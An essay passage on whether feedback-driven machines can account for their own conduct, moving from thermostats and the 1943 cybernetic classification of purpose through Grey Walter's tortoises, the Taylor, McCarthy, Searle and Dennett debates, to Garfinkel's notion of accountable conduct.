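# Can machines that run on feedback account for their own conduct as people do?

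## What separates reacting to a situation from accounting for what one does?

In a cold room, a thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heating on when the air cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. A person in the same room gets up, shuts the window and says "it's freezing". Both responses tend to warm the room. The person's response also has features that the thermostat's seems to lack. Anyone present can see what she is doing, her remark gives a reason for it, and she will have to reply if somebody objects.

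Several fields bear on whether that extra side marks a difference in kind or a person is only a far more complicated regulator than a thermostat. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener described as the study of communication and control in the animal and the machine, began from what animals and machines have in common. Ethnomethodology, which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded, began from ordinary social life; ten Have (2005) describes it as the study of how the members of a group create and maintain a sense of order and intelligibility. Philosophers have asked what it means to act for a reason or to follow a rule. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people, and lately language models (programs that produce text), report on their own behaviour. These fields often use the same words for different things, so the terms need some care at the start.

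### One cycle of a thermostat

*Feedback Systems*, a control engineering textbook (Åström and Murray, 2008), defines feedback as the connection of two or more changing systems so that each influences the other. In the cold room, the temperature controls the thermostat's switch, and the switch changes the temperature through the boiler and radiators. A heater on a timer runs from six to eight whatever the weather, and nothing about the room affects its switch. Engineers call the thermostat's arrangement a closed loop and the timer's an open loop.

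The closed loop needs a sensor, a target (the "setpoint" on the dial), an error (the target minus the measured temperature), and a switch that responds to the error. The example cycle below uses the switching temperatures given above, but its extremes of 19.3 °C and 20.8 °C are only illustrative.

| Moment in the cycle | Room (°C) | Error (°C) | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room has cooled to the lower limit | 19.5 | +0.5 | switches on |
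| Radiators are still warming up | 19.3 | +0.7 | on |
| Room passes the target, rising | 20.0 | 0 | stays on |
| Room reaches the upper limit | 20.5 | −0.5 | switches off |
| Radiators give up their remaining heat | 20.8 | −0.8 | off |
| Room passes the target, falling | 20.0 | 0 | stays off |
| Room is back at the lower limit | 19.5 | +0.5 | switches on |

The thermostat doesn't switch at the target itself. At 20.0 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last reached, so even this device's state depends on its recent past. The gap between the two switching temperatures, called hysteresis, is deliberate. According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, a physics teaching page, it prevents small random fluctuations in the reading from repeatedly switching the heater on and off when the temperature is near the target. The actual temperature swing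 is wider than the gap because the heating element stores heat and keeps releasing it after the current stops.

Better thermostats deal with part of this by turning the heating off before the room reaches the set temperature and letting the stored heat finish warming it, as Åström and Murray explain. Engineers call this anticipation, a word that suggests foresight. In many mechanical thermostats, the anticipator is a fine wire that warms the sensor slightly above room temperature while the heating runs, so the contacts open early.

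The thermostat's "comparison" with the target is also a simple physical mechanism. The sensor in an older household model is a coil of two metals that expand by different amounts. As the air cools, the coil moves, and its free end carries an electrical contact towards a fixed one. Turning the dial turns the coil, so the contact's position depends on both the temperature and the setting. A small magnet near the contacts supplies the hysteresis. The subtraction in the table is a good engineering description of this geometry.

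This is *negative feedback*, a form of control in which the gap between the present state and a target drives the action that reduces the gap. The human body also uses it. The pancreas releases insulin when blood glucose is high and glucagon when it is low, and the two hormones help to hold the concentration at about 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, according to Åström and Murray. The woman at the window has many such loops, including the one that makes her shiver, so a lack of feedback cannot be what sets her apart from the thermostat. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that feedback is enough to make behaviour purposeful, but whether they were right is a separate question.

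### Four things that "accounting for conduct" can mean

Ethnomethodologists use the word *account* broadly, for anything said or done that makes conduct understandable, from a visible gesture to a stated reason. People who disagree about whether machines can account for what they do are sometimes talking about different kinds of account. The four headings below were devised here to sort the sources and are not a standard division in the literature.

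*Describable conduct* is conduct that an observer can explain, whether or not the system helps. A thermostat's conduct is describable because anyone who knows the setting and the temperature can say why the boiler has just fired and predict when it will stop. The observer, however, supplies the explanation. In *Second Order Cybernetics*, the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argues that "controller" and "controlled" are also roles that an observer gives to the parts of a circle. In ordinary language the switch controls the heater, but the heater also causes the switch to open by warming the sensor. We call the switch the controller largely because it uses less energy than the heater does. The stability lies between the two parts rather than in either one.

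Glanville goes further and holds that every system anyone describes is the describer's own construction, a way of dealing with an object. Suppose someone finds an object that stays at the same warm temperature however cold its surroundings are, and cannot see how. She may propose that it contains a heater and a device that turns the heater on and off. On his view, she has constructed that mechanism herself. One can accept his remark about roles without accepting this. A person with a screwdriver can open a thermostat and find the coil and the contact, and an explanation that mentions them is better than one that mentions parts that aren't there. A more modest claim is still sound and is enough here: a system's conduct can be described without the system contributing anything to the description, as is also true of rivers and planets.

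*Displayed conduct* is conduct shaped so that others can recognise what is being done. If the woman rubs her arms as she crosses the room to shut the window, and glances at whoever opened it, the others can see without being told that she is dealing with the cold and is perhaps a little annoyed. This is the core of what Garfinkel meant by calling action "accountable", or observable and reportable. As vom Lehn (2017) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Ethnomethodology*, people seldom have to explain themselves aloud, yet for Garfinkel accountability is a feature of every action. Anyone who compares people with machines by looking only for spoken reasons will therefore miss most of what people do to make themselves understood.

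A *self-explanation* is a system's own statement of what it did and why. When a woman says "It's freezing" just as she shuts a window, the timing makes her remark a reason, even though it mentions neither the window nor herself. If she said it while standing still, it might be a request for somebody else to get up. A self-explanation can also be untrue. Perhaps the street noise was bothering her and the cold was an excuse. A *faithful explanation* matches the process that produced the conduct, and nothing in the form of her remark shows whether it is faithful.

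*Answerability* means that a person can be asked for reasons, challenged on them, and held to them. Suppose a woman shuts a window, saying it is cold, and somebody replies that the room is at 22 °C, or that he opened the window to let out paint fumes. She then has to respond, whether by insisting, giving way, apologising or reopening the window. If she lets the matter drop and complains about the fumes ten minutes later, the others can remind her that she shut the window. She is bound by her explanation even if the cold was only an excuse, and she may be in more trouble if it was. People often invoke rules in the same way. In vom Lehn's example, the rules of basketball become relevant when players turn to them, for instance to treat a player's action as a breach, and a ball game does not become basketball just because a rulebook exists.

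In practice, four things do not always occur together: doing something others can describe, showing them what one is doing, giving a reason for it, and being answerable for it. Someone who kicks off a blanket while asleep does something others can describe but, for the moment, none of the rest applies. A driver who slows early and edges towards the kerb shows that he is about to park, but may never state a reason. A witness can be answerable for an act that she cannot explain at all.

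A thermostat's conduct can be described. A plain dial on a wall seems to have nothing more than this, but the case is less clear when the device has a few more parts. Many thermostats have a lamp that lights while the heating is on. It lets people see what the device is doing, which sounds like display, although the designer, not the device, had those people in mind. A panel might read "heating on: room below target". That would be true, and would match the process behind the switching more closely than many human explanations match theirs, but it is unclear whether the statement is the thermostat's own or the manufacturer's, printed in advance. When a thermostat heats an empty house through August, the householder resets it or complains to the installer, which leaves open whether another sort of machine could take the complaint itself. A thermostat is too simple to settle these questions.

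### Degree and kind

Two things differ *in degree* when they share some property and one has more of it. Heating controls offer a clear case. An on-off thermostat lets the temperature swing. A proportional controller, the next step up in the University of Exeter's account, supplies power in proportion to the error, so that W = P × e, where W is the heater's power, e is the error and P is a fixed gain. If P is 500 watts per degree and the room loses 1,000 watts when it stands at 18 °C, the temperature settles there, two degrees short of the target, because the heater gives out power only while some error remains. Engineers cure the shortfall, and damp the overshoot that comes with a high gain, by adding two terms:

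W = P × (e + D × rate of change of e + I × accumulated e)

The constants D and I set how much weight the controller gives to the error's trend and to its history. The controller also acts on the error's present size, and it holds a temperature much better than a simple switch does. Its action still depends only on the error, as the switch's did.

A *difference in kind* is a difference that no increase in a shared ability would remove. In chess, a rook is faster than a king, but on an empty board either can reach any square with enough moves, so their reach differs only by degree. A bishop's reach differs from theirs in kind. If it starts on a white square, it can never reach a black one, however many moves it makes, because the rule for its moves keeps it on the same colour.

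Water warms a degree at a time and then boils. Steam behaves so differently from water that the two might seem to be different kinds of thing, but more of the same heating turns one into the other. Philosophers sometimes call this a superficial difference in kind, as opposed to a radical one. On the definition used here, it is a difference of degree, however abrupt the change. Much optimism about machines assumes that giving reasons is similar, so that a system will start to give them once its regulation is complicated enough. Anyone who denies this has to identify what would prevent it, as a bishop's colour prevents it from reaching squares of the other colour however many moves it makes. The fact that thermostats don't give reasons supports neither side, since a king can cross the board but not in one move.

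Suppose that answering for what one does differs in kind from controlling temperature, so that no improvement to a thermostat would ever amount to it. It would still not follow that everything people build lacks this ability. Oysters cannot learn songs and humans can, but however deep that difference is, we could not infer from it whether thrushes can. To extend the conclusion from thermostats to all artefacts, the argument needs the further premise that every artefact works as a thermostat does, or at least lacks whatever thermostats lack. "Machine" can mean a device that only reduces an error or anything that somebody has made, so a conclusion about the first is easily mistaken for a conclusion about the second.

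### Two senses of "reflexive"

The word "reflexive" causes trouble here because it can mean either thoughtful or unthinking. Merriam-Webster's definitions include both "marked by or capable of reflection" and "characterized by habitual and unthinking behavior". Garg (2023), in a daily column on words, therefore lists it among words to avoid and quotes an example of each use. In a 2012 Nevada newspaper, a speaker contrasts doing something "out of a reflexive nature" with thinking about it. In a 2001 book, the ability to think and be reflexive is what raises the mind to the definition of a human being. Both uses come from a Latin verb meaning to bend back, as does "reflex", the automatic response to a stimulus.

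"Reflexive" can mean different things when applied to thermostats and to people, so someone can correctly call both reflexive without having compared them.

Garfinkel uses the word differently again, but keeps the idea of bending back. In ethnomethodology, *reflexive* describes accounts that are part of the situation they make understandable. "It's freezing" explains why she shuts the window, and shutting the window shows what the remark is for. The remark also adds a complaint to the situation, and the person who opened the window may have to respond to it. None of this requires anyone to stop and reflect. From here on, "reflexive" has only Garfinkel's sense. The unthinking sort of behaviour is a *reflex-like response*, an output triggered by an input without regard to how anyone will understand it, such as a shiver or the click of the thermostat's contacts. The inward-looking sort, in which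 a system monitors its own monitoring, is *higher-order monitoring*.

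## How far does feedback make a machine like a person?

People built feedback devices for more than two thousand years before anyone argued that the devices had purposes. In the third century BC Ktesibios, a mechanic in Alexandria, kept the water supplying his clock at a constant level with a mechanism much like the float valve in a toilet tank. James Watt's governor of 1788 kept a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine sped up, two spinning metal balls swung outwards and narrowed the steam valve's opening. Both inventions appear in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a short history of feedback control.

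The argument about purpose grew out of a wartime project. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build an apparatus that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled their conclusion that feedback operated in the apparatus and in the people who worked the gun and flew the plane. The predictor was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in general as action that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended one. The two men developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which argued that one scheme could classify the behaviour of both machines and living things.

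### The classification of 1943

In their scheme, Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and how that output relates to its input (any outside event that modifies the object). They set aside its materials and internal workings. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Because that definition covers nearly everything, they divided behaviour four times.

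| What the division depends on | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Where the energy comes from | Active: the object itself supplies it | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Whether there is a goal | Purposeful: lifting a glass of water to drink | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Whether signals from the goal guide the act under way | Feedback: a target-seeking torpedo | No feedback: a snake's strike at a frog |
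| Whether the object acts on an extrapolated future | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Most of the later argument was about the word "purposeful". Rosenblueth and colleagues applied it to behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition that puts the object into a "definite correlation" with something else, either a thing or an event, in space or in time. They conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, but defended the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects a purpose, and the right muscles then contract in the right order without further instruction. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain makes the muscles contract without that purpose. They thought this was why such experiments had explained so little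 about voluntary movement.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that not all machines have purposes. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any particular final condition, and a gun fires just as well without a target. The paper treats a target-seeking torpedo differently because its purpose is intrinsic to how it performs. One simple way to build such a torpedo is to put a microphone on each side of its nose and have the rudder steer it towards the side that picks up more noise from the target ship's propellers. If the ship turns, the sound shifts and the torpedo turns too.

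"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "feedback" to mean negative feedback, the kind a thermostat uses. The paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. Its example is a snake striking at a frog, which is over before a nerve impulse from the eye could alter it. The two statements are consistent if the snake needs a signal from the frog only to begin the strike, while a target-seeking torpedo needs signals from the ship until it arrives.

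Predictions differ in order. A cat running to where the mouse will be makes a first-order prediction by extrapolating one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. On this account, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell indicates only how near the source is. The organisation of the nervous system is also a limit, and Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it likely that a rat or a dog could not manage a third- or fourth-order prediction. They suggested that part of the observable gap between people and other mammals may be that people are potentially capable of quite high orders.

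Some heating controls count as predictive. The improved controller described earlier responds to e + D × rate of change of e, where e is the error. Suppose the room is 2 °C too cold, the error is shrinking by 0.1 °C a minute, and D is 5 minutes. The sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 °C, which is the expected error in five minutes if the trend holds. The controller acts on a prediction, as the cat does, so it belongs in the same class.

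An order of prediction is a count, so it is a poor candidate for a difference in kind. If a dog's brain stops at second-order prediction, no amount of practice will take the dog to the third order, but a brain with more capacity of the same sort might get there. On this suggestion, people would be further along the same scale as the cat and the controller. The examples also all involve the paths of objects through space, and in none of them does the hunter or thrower have to foresee how somebody else will understand the throw.

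### Tremor as a feedback fault

The best evidence for continuity between machines and people came from a breakdown of feedback. Feedback can make behaviour worse when corrections are too large or too late. For example, a machine steering towards a light might turn by k times its present error at each correction. The errors below are illustrative and start from 10 degrees, with a minus sign when the machine has swung past the light.

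| k | Error after each of the next three corrections (degrees) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | settles smoothly |
| 1.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25 | swings, then settles |
| 2.2 | −12, 14.4, −17.3 | swings more and more widely |

In the last row, every correction follows the rule exactly, and following it moves the machine away from its target. Engineers would say the loop lacks damping.

Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth about oscillations in the nervous system, and he cited purpose tremor, a condition in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when he is asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the likeness to an undamped machine so vivid that they proposed that the cerebellum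 controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

The analogy is more than a loose comparison, because the engineers knew how an undamped loop fails before they heard about the patients, and the analogy produced a hypothesis that physiologists could investigate. It strongly supports the view that carrying a glass depends on feedback, but it doesn't show that everything the patient does with the glass works in the same way. If he says "sorry, my hand does that" and asks for a straw, the failed loop in his arm doesn't explain the apology.

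Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that whether scientists should always study machines and organisms by the same methods depends on whether either group has a qualitatively distinct characteristic that the other lacks. No such difference had appeared "so far", they wrote. Both groups showed the same broad classes of behaviour, though narrower classes could be exclusive to one. For example, no machine of the time could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known animal rolled on wheels.

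Pickering writes that the essay erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. That is fair for behaviour as the essay classified it, but Rosenblueth and colleagues also reported "deep differences" inside them. Organisms are largely protein and conduct electricity by ions, while machines are mostly metal and conduct it by electrons. A television receiver of the time built its picture by rapidly scanning one point after another, whereas the human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel. These differences did not trouble Rosenblueth and colleagues, because their method left out internal structure.

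The same choice of method limits the significance of Rosenblueth and colleagues' finding that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had appeared "so far". A spoken remark changes the surroundings, so it counts as behaviour under their scheme and can be classified by whether it serves a goal. The scheme does not cover whether the remark is a reason, or whether anyone could object to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that each of their divisions picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily and leaves an "amorphous remainder". If giving reasons differs in kind from steering a torpedo, the difference would fall in that remainder, and their survey would not have found it.

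### Grey Walter's tortoise and the mirror

In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two small robots that showed how much an observer may see in a simple feedback loop. He made them at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, named them Elmer and Elsie, and called them tortoises because of their shells. He described them in *An Imitation of Life* (1950) and *The Living Brain* (1953).

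Each tortoise ran on three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel, and another rotated the column that held it, always in the same direction. A photocell on the column faced whichever way the wheel pointed. The shell hung loosely, so a bump closed an electrical contact. Two vacuum tubes amplified the signals, and relays switched the motors between speeds.

| Condition | Steering motor | Driving motor | Resulting path |
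|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no light | full speed | half speed | loops across the floor while the photocell sweeps round |
| Moderate light | off | full speed | runs towards the light |
| Very bright light | half speed | full speed | curves away |
| Shell touches something | alternates | alternates | pushes and turns until free |

The tortoise approaches a lamp by feedback, since its movements change the light reaching its photocell and that light controls its steering. When the sweeping photocell catches the lamp, the steering stops and the tortoise drives forward. Its aim is never perfect, so it drifts until the light falls off the photocell, and the steering column starts turning again until the photocell faces the lamp. Close up, the light is bright enough to turn the machine aside, and it wanders around the lamp without running into it. When the battery is low, the amplifier becomes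 less sensitive, so the bright lamp inside the charging hutch no longer repels the tortoise, which drives in and connects itself to the charger. Anyone watching is likely to think of an animal going home to feed. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) would class this behaviour as active and purposeful, with feedback but without prediction, the same class as the amoeba's.

Walter had also fitted a small lamp at the front to show when the steering motor was running. The lamp had an unplanned effect when the tortoise faced a mirror. The photocell picked up the lamp's reflection and the steering stopped, which put the lamp out. With the reflection gone, the steering started again and the lamp came back on. The tortoise stayed at the mirror, flickering and jigging, in Walter's phrase, "like a clumsy Narcissus". He observed that if an animal behaved this way, people judging by behaviour alone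 might accept it as evidence of some degree of self-awareness.

His remark can be read as a claim for the tortoise or as a warning about the test, and the circuit supports the second reading. Nothing in the circuit registers whether the light reaching the photocell comes from the tortoise's own lamp or another's. When two tortoises met face to face, each was attracted by the other's lamp and put out its own, which produced a different dance. An observer could therefore tell the two situations apart, but the tortoises could detect only whether light was present. An article in the magazine Cosmonaut suggests that an observer who had been told the tortoises were real animals could reasonably call them intelligent. That may be so, but if he then looked under the shell, he would have to reconsider what the behaviour at the mirror showed. He could still describe the machine as seeking light, because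 the photocell, relays and motors support that description.

### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) that the trouble began earlier, with the essay's definition of purpose. The essay defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so by that definition, he argued, a motionless object among moving ones is behaving. He also objected that the essay uses "correlation" to define a goal without defining correlation, which ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related in some way.

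Very little is then needed for something to have a goal. A clock that breaks down at exactly midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a final condition in definite correlation with an event, so it behaved purposefully by the 1943 definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues had offered the roulette wheel as a model of purposelessness, but a weight fixed to its rim makes it stop at the same place every time, which gives it a purpose by the same definition.

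Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with both a hole in a ship and torpedo fragments on the seabed, and we call the hit the goal because we know what the navy wanted. Goals that don't exist are also difficult to explain by feedback. In 1918 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had given the example of a person hunting for a pin in a room that has none. She is plainly looking for something, even though no signals come from a pin and her search never ends with her having one.

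Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the essay. They conceded some ground by adding a class of passive purposeful behaviour, which included the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel, but held firm on the main issue. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver was a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. They argued that purpose is useful to science only if it can be recognised from the act, without speculation about the nature of the thing that acts, and that people and machines do not differ as objects of scientific inquiry.

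The example of the car answers part of the objection. If the man dodges left, the car turns left, and if he doubles back, it turns round. An observer can test for this by varying what the man does. The broken clock fails the test, because it would have stopped at the same moment even if the New Year had come an hour later. Requiring an object to keep reaching the same result when circumstances change therefore rules out Taylor's clock. The stricter class of 1943, purpose with negative feedback, nearly includes this requirement. The requirement is less help with the missing pin. An observer can still say that the woman is looking for one, but only by supposing something about her beyond her relation to any object in the room.

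Taylor's second paper of 1950, a rejoinder, makes that supposition explicit. Rosenblueth and Wiener had criticised him for offering no account of purpose himself, and he admitted that this was fair. He now proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He took "belief" very broadly to cover ordinary cases. On his account, a man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. In a footnote he added that people do not have to observe their own behaviour to find out what their purpose is. The murderous driver knows whom he is chasing before he turns the wheel, while an observer at the roadside has to watch what he does to find out.

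That footnote touches on self-explanation, but the exchange remained about the observer's question. Taylor's broad sense of "belief" also made his position harder to defend, because if a man can believe something about a chair without thinking of it, it is no longer obvious why a device can't believe something about a room.

### Does a thermostat believe that the room is cold?

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought it useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. On this view, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about whether the heater is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or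 any belief that it has beliefs.

He did not think anyone needs the word "belief" to understand a thermostat. He compared ascribing beliefs to one with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Someone who dealt only with empty sets and single objects would have no use for numbers, but a theory of number would be clumsier without the two smallest ones. A theory of belief should likewise be able to start from the simplest case and extend to programs whose workings nobody can easily follow.

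The philosopher John Searle took McCarthy's position as a reason to reject the theory behind it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced his Chinese room argument, he insisted that the study of the mind starts from facts such as people having beliefs and thermostats not having them, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He argued that real beliefs can be strong or hesitant, rational or superstitious, and that a piece of metal on a wall could not have beliefs of this kind. He thought people talk as if it could because we make tools for our own purposes and extend our states of mind to them when we describe what they do.

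Searle's argument is persuasive against McCarthy's thermostat, and the device's simplicity explains why better than his list of kinds of belief does. Suppose somebody puts a candle under the thermostat in a freezing room. The coil warms and the heating goes off. One observer may say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is warm, and another that it correctly registers a warm coil. Nothing in the device makes one description more accurate than the other. Searle's argument is less helpful for more complex machines, because it starts from a judgment about thermostats that most people share, and people would not agree in the same way about everything engineers might build.

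Daniel Dennett imagined such a machine in *True Believers* (1981). He agreed that a plain thermostat's link to the world is too limited to make its states about temperature in particular, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve. He then gave the thermostat an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is. With some knowledge of geography, if it learned that it was in Winnipeg in December, it could infer that it was probably somewhere cold. He also gave it more to do, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

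With each addition it becomes harder to reconnect the device to a water tank without rebuilding it. In the candle case, when the coil is warm but the people are shivering, the system's two sources of information now conflict, and it can respond to the conflict. "The room is warm" and "the coil is warm" now describe different states of the machine. Dennett concluded that there is no magic moment when a device that merely reacts turns into one that represents the world. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this method works reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the system really believes.

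Dennett's series from the thermostat to a believer is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but it doesn't settle whether the difference is one of degree. He added sight, hearing, background knowledge and new powers of action rather than increasing a single ability. A bishop can become a queen by small additions to the rule for its moves, each allowing it one more square along a rank or file. Yet the first addition already lets it reach a square of the other colour, which a bishop can never do. A gradual path is therefore compatible with a difference in kind between controlling an error and whatever the additions supply. The path still counts heavily against the idea that no artefact could have beliefs, since somebody could try to build each of Dennett's additions.

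All of these disputes could proceed without anyone asking the system a question or the system explaining anything. An observer watches the torpedo, the tortoise or the thermostat, works out which description predicts it best, and argues with colleagues about whether "purpose" or "belief" is the right word. We can call conduct studied this way describable conduct. The case for continuity between machines and people is strong here, and Taylor and Searle dispute how much the descriptions mean without denying that they often work.

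Dennett's thermostat comes close to having to account for its conduct when it buys fuel. Dennett gave it an ear and did not mention a voice, but a dealer must be able to recognise a message as an order before he fills a tank. If the order is twice the usual size, he may ring up to ask why, and if it was a mistake, he may still expect somebody to pay.

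## What did Garfinkel mean by accountable conduct?

Garfinkel thought that everything people do together depends on the kind of recognition the fuel dealer needs before he fills a tank. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) recommended that sociologists treat what people do to produce an everyday setting as identical with what they do to make it "account-able", or observable and reportable. Koschmann (2019) writes in *Tracing the Seminal Notion of Accountability Across the Garfinkelian Œuvre* that the noun "accountability" first appears in Garfinkel's 1967 book, though his earlier writings already contain elements of the idea.

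The most important word in the recommendation is "identical". Garfinkel thought that people usually show what they are doing simply by doing it, without a separate signal like the indicator a driver flashes when turning a corner.

### Joining a queue

A woman walks into a bakery where five people are waiting for bread.

| What she does | What the others can tell | What somebody has to say |
|---|---|---|
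| Stops a step behind the last man, facing the counter | She wants bread and comes after him | Nothing |
| Moves up when he moves up | She still wants her place | Nothing |
| Stands to one side, reading the price list | She may be waiting or still deciding | "Are you in the queue?" |
| Leaves the line to fetch a jar from a shelf | She may have given up her place | "Could you keep my place?" |
| Walks past everyone to the counter | She seems to be pushing in | "I only want to ask if you sell yeast" |

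She announces nothing in the first two rows, because standing there is how she joins the queue. If she sat outside in her car, intending to be sixth, she wouldn't have joined, and the next person through the door could fairly take the place. A thermostat's lamp, by contrast, is separate from the heating, so the room gets just as warm if somebody cuts the lamp's wire.

The others act on what they see. The next person to arrive stands behind her, which treats her as part of the queue and makes it one person longer. Her position makes sense because there is a queue, which exists only because people keep taking up positions like hers. This mutual dependence is what Garfinkel meant by calling accounts reflexive.

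Rawls (2008) argues in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies* that an action has to show an order that others in the situation can recognise, whatever the person's private motives. The woman may want a loaf or only to get out of the rain, and the same requirement applies. Even a pickpocket who wants to look like a customer has to queue as competently as anyone else.

The claim is less convincing for things people do alone. Anyone who walked in on a man boiling an egg would recognise what he was doing, but the egg would harden even if nobody could. Doing something and making it recognisable are most plausibly the same thing when the action depends partly on other people recognising it, as queuing, greeting, ordering and promising do. Even a queue can work without much of this recognition. Some shops hand out numbered tickets, and customers can then stand where they like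 because the numbers record the order that their positions used to show.

### What the words leave out

Philosophers call expressions like "I'm next" *indexical* because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. Garfinkel thought that this kind of dependence runs through ordinary talk, not just words like "I" and "here". Koschmann points out that Garfinkel meant it to cover actions too. For example, a man who stands a step behind a stranger is queuing if they are in a bakery, but not if they are in an empty street at night.

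One of Garfinkel's students wrote down a conversation with his wife, with what they said on the left of the page and what they understood on the right. The husband said that Dana had managed to put a penny in a parking meter "without being picked up". According to the right-hand column, Dana was their four-year-old son, his father was driving him home from nursery school, and until that day somebody had always had to lift him to reach the slot. The wife then asked, "Did you take him to the record store?" A stranger would find the question baffling. She had worked out from the penny that they had stopped somewhere, and she knew that her husband had been to the record store at some point, so she was asking whether Dana had been with him. He answered, "No, to the shoe repair shop", meaning that he had taken Dana there and had stopped at the record store earlier, on the way to fetch him.

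Garfinkel concluded that the couple treated each remark as evidence of a pattern they assumed, and used that pattern to decide what the remark meant. They also waited for later remarks to clear up earlier ones. He argued that common understanding therefore "cannot possibly consist of a measured amount of shared agreement". He contrasted it with looking up "precoded entries on a memory drum", an early kind of computer storage. Understanding talk that way would mean picking one meaning from a definite list, under conditions decided beforehand.

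If he was right, understanding isn't a stock that a person or a machine could have more of, which bears on whether they differ only in degree. A sceptic can reply that the right-hand column is itself a list, and that a longer list might be enough. Earlier in the book, Garfinkel describes trying something like this. He pressed students to keep adding to the column until a reader could learn from it literally what the couple had talked about. Each addition needed explaining too, and the students gave up, complaining that the task was impossible. The exercise is good evidence that people never finish putting an understanding into words. It doesn't rule out following the conversation with a limited stock, since the husband and wife did so with ordinary human memories.

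Agreements have the same gap. Suppose a householder goes away and asks a friend to keep the flat at 20 °C, and one day a glazier takes the window out until evening. The friend turns the heating off until the window is back, and nobody thinks she has broken her promise. If she had left the heating on all day and explained that nobody had mentioned glaziers, the householder would have thought her a fool or suspected her of making a point. Garfinkel called the unstated "and so on" in any agreement the *et cetera clause*. It lets people treat an agreement as having always covered cases that nobody had thought of when they made it.

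A thermostat would have run the boiler all Tuesday. Some manufacturers add a sensor that detects an open window, but an engineer has to think of that possibility first, whereas the friend didn't need anyone to think of it for her.

### Breaking the rules to find them

People seldom state expectations of this kind, so Garfinkel looked for them by breaking them. In *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust" as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions*, Garfinkel (1963) proposed starting with a stable arrangement and asking what one could do to cause trouble in it, whereas sociologists usually ask what keeps it stable. He began with games, because their rules are easy to state. A player of noughts and crosses expects to choose from the moves the game allows, whatever she wants. She also expects her opponent to keep to the same limits, and she expects him to expect the same of her.

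He called these *constitutive expectancies*, because a pencil mark counts as a move only among people who hold them. People who deal with each other on the basis of these expectancies trust each other in his special sense. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, stresses that this trust is narrow. It requires only that the others are committed to the practice, are competent at it, and assume the same of you; it does not extend to the whole person. On this definition, one could trust a known swindler in a game of noughts and crosses. Turowetz and Rawls (2021), in *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, describe the *trust conditions* as the minimum of equality and reciprocity that people need before they can make sense of what they are doing together.

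Garfinkel distinguished a game's basic rules from its preference rules. When somebody breaks a basic rule, the other players may no longer know what he is doing, but they can still recognize a move that breaks a preference rule. In tennis, for example, a player may hit the ball hard at an opponent's body, but Watson notes that in mixed doubles at a club, men are expected not to do this to women. If a man does it anyway, everyone can still see that he has played a shot, though an unpleasant one.

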